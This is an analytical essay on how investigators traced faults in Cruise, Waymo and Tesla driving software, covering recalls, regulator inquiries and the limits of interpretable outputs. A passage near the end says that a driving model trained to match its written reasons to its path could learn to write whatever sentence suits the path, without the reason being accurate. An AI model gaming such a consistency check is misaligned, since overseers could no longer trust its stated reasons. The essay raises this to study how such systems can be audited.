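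Cruise thus treated the decision to pull over as the defect. In the recall, it did not mention the loss of tracking, the map or the planner's failure to anticipate the first collision. Investigators might have started with the planner instead if they had looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the injury, as researchers do with the run records of language-model agents.

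Cruise also doesn't explain in the form how it changed the detector. It may have improved the detector's estimate of where an impact occurred, or it may only have made the car remain stopped after more kinds of collision. The second change would be easier to verify, because it would work even if the tracker still lost people who fall in front of the car.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise spent three weeks reviewing driving data and running simulations to produce the estimate. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. If such collisions happen at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. The crash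 is therefore some evidence against the optimistic end of the range.

### Who could read the logs

Exponent had far more information than most outsiders get. It used Webviz, a tool Cruise built to display recorded data, to review the outputs of perception, prediction and planning frame by frame. It also had footage from the car's cameras, diagrams of the software, the settings for the car's response to collisions and Cruise's own analysis of the crash. It inspected the car and interviewed Cruise's engineers repeatedly. Without the diagrams and the engineers, Exponent could not have told from a log entry for a side impact that the detector had taken the position from the tracker.

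Cruise supplied nearly all of this material and was also paying for the work. Exponent warns that it cannot guarantee the material was accurate or complete, and that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Still, he used the reports' page references and graphs to challenge Exponent's conclusion about braking, so an outsider could check some of the company's case even though the record was partly redacted.

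Other robotaxi companies could also learn from the complete record. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that they should study one another's failures, as airlines do after a plane crash.

Some people working for Cruise had evidence that the car kept moving after the impact before most of the company knew. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. At the scene, a contractor saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and took photographs. Yet at 12:16 a.m., communications staff drafted a statement telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

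The car's full video became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify employees until 6:28, after it had processed the rest of the data. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45.

### What the regulators saw

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials later that day, according to Quinn Emanuel. None of those who briefed the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, mentioned it. The briefers had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself".

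The 45-second video had no sound and showed nine camera views at once, so the dragging, visible in only one of them, was easy to miss. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, by contrast, saw it without technical trouble and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

The California DMV (2023) gave a different account in its order suspending Cruise's permit for driverless testing, writing that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the car's later movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA, and received the rest of the footage on 13 October. According to CBS News, Cruise responded that it had shared information, including video, with its regulators.

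Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to. But the firm did not interview the DMV officials. A forensic review of Cruise's systems also could not determine which version the officials had seen, even though Cruise's record of the car's movements was accurate to hundredths of a second.

NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting. It later found that Cruise had left the dragging out of two crash reports it was legally required to file. Cruise had to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. It had also reviewed its earlier reports and amended four others to add details about what the driving system had done.

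Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record.

In January 2025, NHTSA closed its own investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the recall and an analysis of 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. By then Cruise had ceased operations, and no version of its driving system was running on public roads.

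## Waymo's school-bus violations and driving by larger networks

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its robotaxis on the road after Cruise shut down. By December 2025 it was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in five US cities. During that school year, some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, is out.

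### What the school districts counted

By 5 December 2025, Austin's school district knew of 20 violations and Atlanta's knew of six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) put the totals at 23 and nine in late January. Cameras on school buses recorded the Austin violations, so the evidence did not come only from Waymo. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) describes videos in which a Waymo crossed a double yellow line at least three times.

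Waymo said that none of the cars hit anyone. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. These totals don't show who drives more safely around school buses, because people drive most of the cars in Austin. A fair comparison needs the number of encounters for each group. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

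### A prediction and a rule about giving way

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles. The form's field for the cause is blank, but the description of the defect explains it fairly clearly. Waymo's software has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most cars in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the stop arm to get out of the way.

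Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. With the fix, the software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Waymo explains well how two parts of the system interacted, but gives much less information about the prediction itself. It doesn't explain why the new method made a stationary car seem to be obstructing a stationary bus. The fix, as Waymo describes it, mainly changes which consideration takes priority. After the Tempe crash, Uber similarly changed a rule so that a classifier's errors would do less harm.

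The explanation may not cover every violation. Waymo writes that the behaviour appeared only with the new release, but Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025. Any violation there before September must have had another cause. Waymo also links only 12 citations to the defect, but this is weak evidence because not every violation leads to a citation.

### Violations after the fix

In a letter of 20 November 2025, Austin's school district reported five incidents that month after Waymo had updated its software, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of these cars may not have had the fix yet, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. Later violations are harder to explain this way, because Austin's 20th came after Waymo said it had repaired every car, and CBS News had counted at least four such violations by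 late January.

The best-documented case happened on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

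Here a human agent gave the wrong answer. The question and answer make the mistake easy to locate, but the report doesn't explain why the software needed to ask or what the agent could see. It also doesn't establish what the car would have done with the right answer. The NTSB could replay the sensor data to investigate why the software asked, and check the agent's screen recording to investigate what the agent could see.

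The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA's notice marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

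The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of the incidents came after it. Suppose the faulty release caused one violation a week for nine weeks, and the fix then halved the rate for 25 school weeks. There would be 9 violations before the fix and 12.5 after it, or 58% of the total. A growing fleet would increase that share. The later incidents show that the fix and the other changes in the same release did not end the problem.

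None of the official documents published by early December 2026 gives a final finding on the cause.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's preliminary evaluation | Opened October 2025 | Closed in favour of the recall query |
| Waymo's recall report | 10 December 2025 | The company's own account of the cause |
| NTSB's report on the 12 January incident | 3 March 2026 | Preliminary, with no probable cause |
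| NHTSA's recall query | 6 November 2026 | Open, with no finding on the fix |

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean it comes out in 2027 or early 2028.

### What Waymo's components pass to one another

Waymo described its current design in a December 2025 essay, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. One large network combines the readings from cameras, lidar and radar. A slower vision-language model, which takes images and text, helps with rare situations. Both feed a third part, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. The parts pass one another vectors called embeddings, and Waymo can train them all together, from sensor readings to driving.

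Waymo's networks also produce structured outputs, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, so Waymo doesn't call the system purely end-to-end. A separate layer in the car checks each proposed path before the car follows it. If a car passed a school bus, an investigator with full access could therefore read the structured outputs, the proposed path and the result of the check.

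| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Objects and attributes | Did the software register a school bus with its stop arm out? |
| Predicted paths | Did it expect the bus to pull away? |
| Planned path | When did it first plan to move? |
| Result of the separate check | Did the check approve that plan? |
| Messages to remote staff | What did the car ask, and what was the reply? |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply, for each incident, video alongside renderings of the planned path and other road users' predicted paths, video of any remote assistance, and a short explanation of the decision. If the behaviour was "not fully interpretable" from these, Waymo had to add further views of perception, planning or anything else that influenced it.

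The embeddings make these records less conclusive. In the household robot with a narrow interface, the planner receives only the written goal. Waymo's planner receives embeddings as well as the list of objects, so it can use information that the list leaves out or ignore something on the list. If the record contains "school bus, stop arm out" and the car drives on, an investigator can rule out a failure to detect the arm but can't assume that the planner used that entry. To find out, an engineer would have to change the recorded scene, for instance by editing out the arm, and rerun the software.

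### One network from cameras to steering

Tesla and the London company Wayve have gone further than Waymo towards end-to-end driving. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) reached most American customers in early 2024. Tesla said this version replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single network. Unlike a Waymo, a car running FSD (Supervised) needs a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over.

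The main argument for the design is that interfaces written by people lose information. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, compared birds that want to cross the road with birds that want to stay in it. A driver can tell them apart at a glance, but a planner that receives only "bird, 12 metres ahead" can't. Engineers could add a field for the bird's intention, but other cases would need other fields, and the list would never be complete.

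The Tempe crash supports this argument, because Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A network that kept all of its information might have detected that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It might also have learned to ignore her movement, in which case engineers would have had no rule to find and correct.

In response to the worry about opacity, Elluswamy argues that engineers can also train the same network to produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space, a list of objects or a description in words. This is true, so "black box" is a poor description of such a system. An investigator could use these outputs to check whether the network had enough information to recognise a lorry.

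They don't form a bottleneck, however. Suppose developers train a network to minimise *L*_driving + *λL*_objects, the same kind of sum as for a concept bottleneck model, with a list of objects in place of the concepts. A large *λ* forces the network to produce an accurate list, but it doesn't force the part that steers to use the information behind that list. The network could list a school bus correctly while steering mostly according to whether the car ahead is moving. Both terms would stay low as long as cars ahead usually stop for school buses.

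The same objection applies to the structured outputs in Waymo's system, unless a separate check acts on them. If that check blocks any path past an extended stop arm, the object list constrains the car regardless of what information the network used to choose the path. The companies' designs therefore differ less in how well they explain a decision than in how well they can block one.

### What NHTSA learned about Tesla's system

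In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes involving Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and airborne dust. Its closing summary for the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, and an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either didn't detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In crashes it found through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

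So investigators could establish that a particular intermediate step had failed, even in a system that relies heavily on trained networks, but they did not explain why the software lost track of the vehicles. The evidence about end-to-end driving is also limited, because the fatal crash happened in November 2023, before most customers had version 12. NHTSA's summary doesn't give the software version in each crash.

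Tesla estimated that an updated system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine incidents. It also told NHTSA that it had been unable to identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling. NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage of an investigation, in March 2026. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the software version in each crash, annotated video and renderings of the planned path. It also asked for details of two versions of a failsafe that detects poor visibility: the size of the training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, ten random examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe, and counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms.

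These are sensible questions to ask about a trained component. If the failsafe misses 2% of foggy scenes, NHTSA can judge whether that is acceptable without understanding the network, though the figure would not explain why the failsafe missed the fog in a particular crash. NHTSA also asked for the threshold at which the failsafe triggers. A lower threshold would catch more fog but produce more false alarms, the same trade-off that led Uber to delay emergency braking.

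Company documents can reveal a cause that people can't find by examining the network. Tesla had given NHTSA a document called "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA asked for the messages, test records and safety assessments behind it. Tesla began removing radar from its approach in 2021, so these records might show what its engineers expected the cameras to miss.

A second investigation concerns Teslas that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under a federal crash-reporting order and four media reports. For each incident involving an actual or alleged crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to show how the software classified traffic lights and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct or disagreed with the map,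 and what the car planned to do. Such a timeline would resemble the one from Tempe, with labels in one column and plans in another.

According to NHTSA, Tesla estimated that it could answer the detailed questions for 10 incidents a week. At that rate, 80 separate incidents would take eight weeks, and Tesla's own records may contain more. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla another extension.

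### Driving models that write a reason

Some developers train driving models to comment on their own driving. Wayve's LINGO-2, from 2024, does this in English. Wayve acknowledged that it still had to measure how well the comments matched the model's decisions.

NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) includes such a measurement. The model writes a short reason, such as slowing down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and produces a path for the car. During a final stage of reinforcement learning, a program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning left, and rewards the model if they match the manoeuvre in the text. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved consistency between reasons and actions by 37% and the quality of the reasons, as graded by another model, by 45%.

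Comparing the model's text with the car's path is useful, because a car that announces a stop and then accelerates would confuse anyone who relied on its text. But a match doesn't show that the car acted for the stated reason. Suppose the model writes "stopping for the school bus" and stops, when it would have stopped anyway for the car in front. The text and the path match, but the model may drive past the bus the next time the road ahead is clear.

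Training on the consistency score can also improve the match between the stated reason and the path without making the reason more accurate, since the model could learn to write whatever sentence suits the path it is about to take. The part that produces the path can draw on the camera images as well as the text. Even if the score is high, someone still has to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes, as with the written reasoning of language models. For the school bus, this means removing the bus from the video but leaving the car in front, then removing the car but leaving the bus.

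### Comparing the investigations

Investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes produced fuller explanations than NHTSA has so far published about Tesla. Uber's and Cruise's modular designs probably helped. Waymo's engineers could also trace their first school-bus fault to a prediction that triggered a rule. But these cases differ in too many other ways to show that modular systems are easier to investigate.

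With the companies' help, investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes could replay the cars' logs, but much of the Tesla evidence is not public. For example, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (December 2025) asked NHTSA to withhold marked material about 22 reported incidents. As with the redacted Cruise report, an explanation missing from the public record may be confidential rather than unknown.

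Severity also affects how thoroughly investigators examine an incident. The NTSB spent about 20 months on one death in Tempe. Waymo's school-bus violations injured nobody, and in its Tesla cases NHTSA divided its attention among many incidents, in which a human driver's behaviour also mattered.

The investigators also have different powers and aims. The NTSB looks for a probable cause, but it can only recommend changes (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). NHTSA can seek a recall and fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer its questions. It has to decide whether a vehicle has a safety defect, which it can do without learning why a network lost sight of a car.

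On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent letters to Waymo and Tesla about traffic violations, asking each company what its software planned and how the company explains the software's behaviour. Comparing the answers would be a fairer test of the two designs than comparing a fatal crash in 2018 with a car that passed a school bus in 2025.
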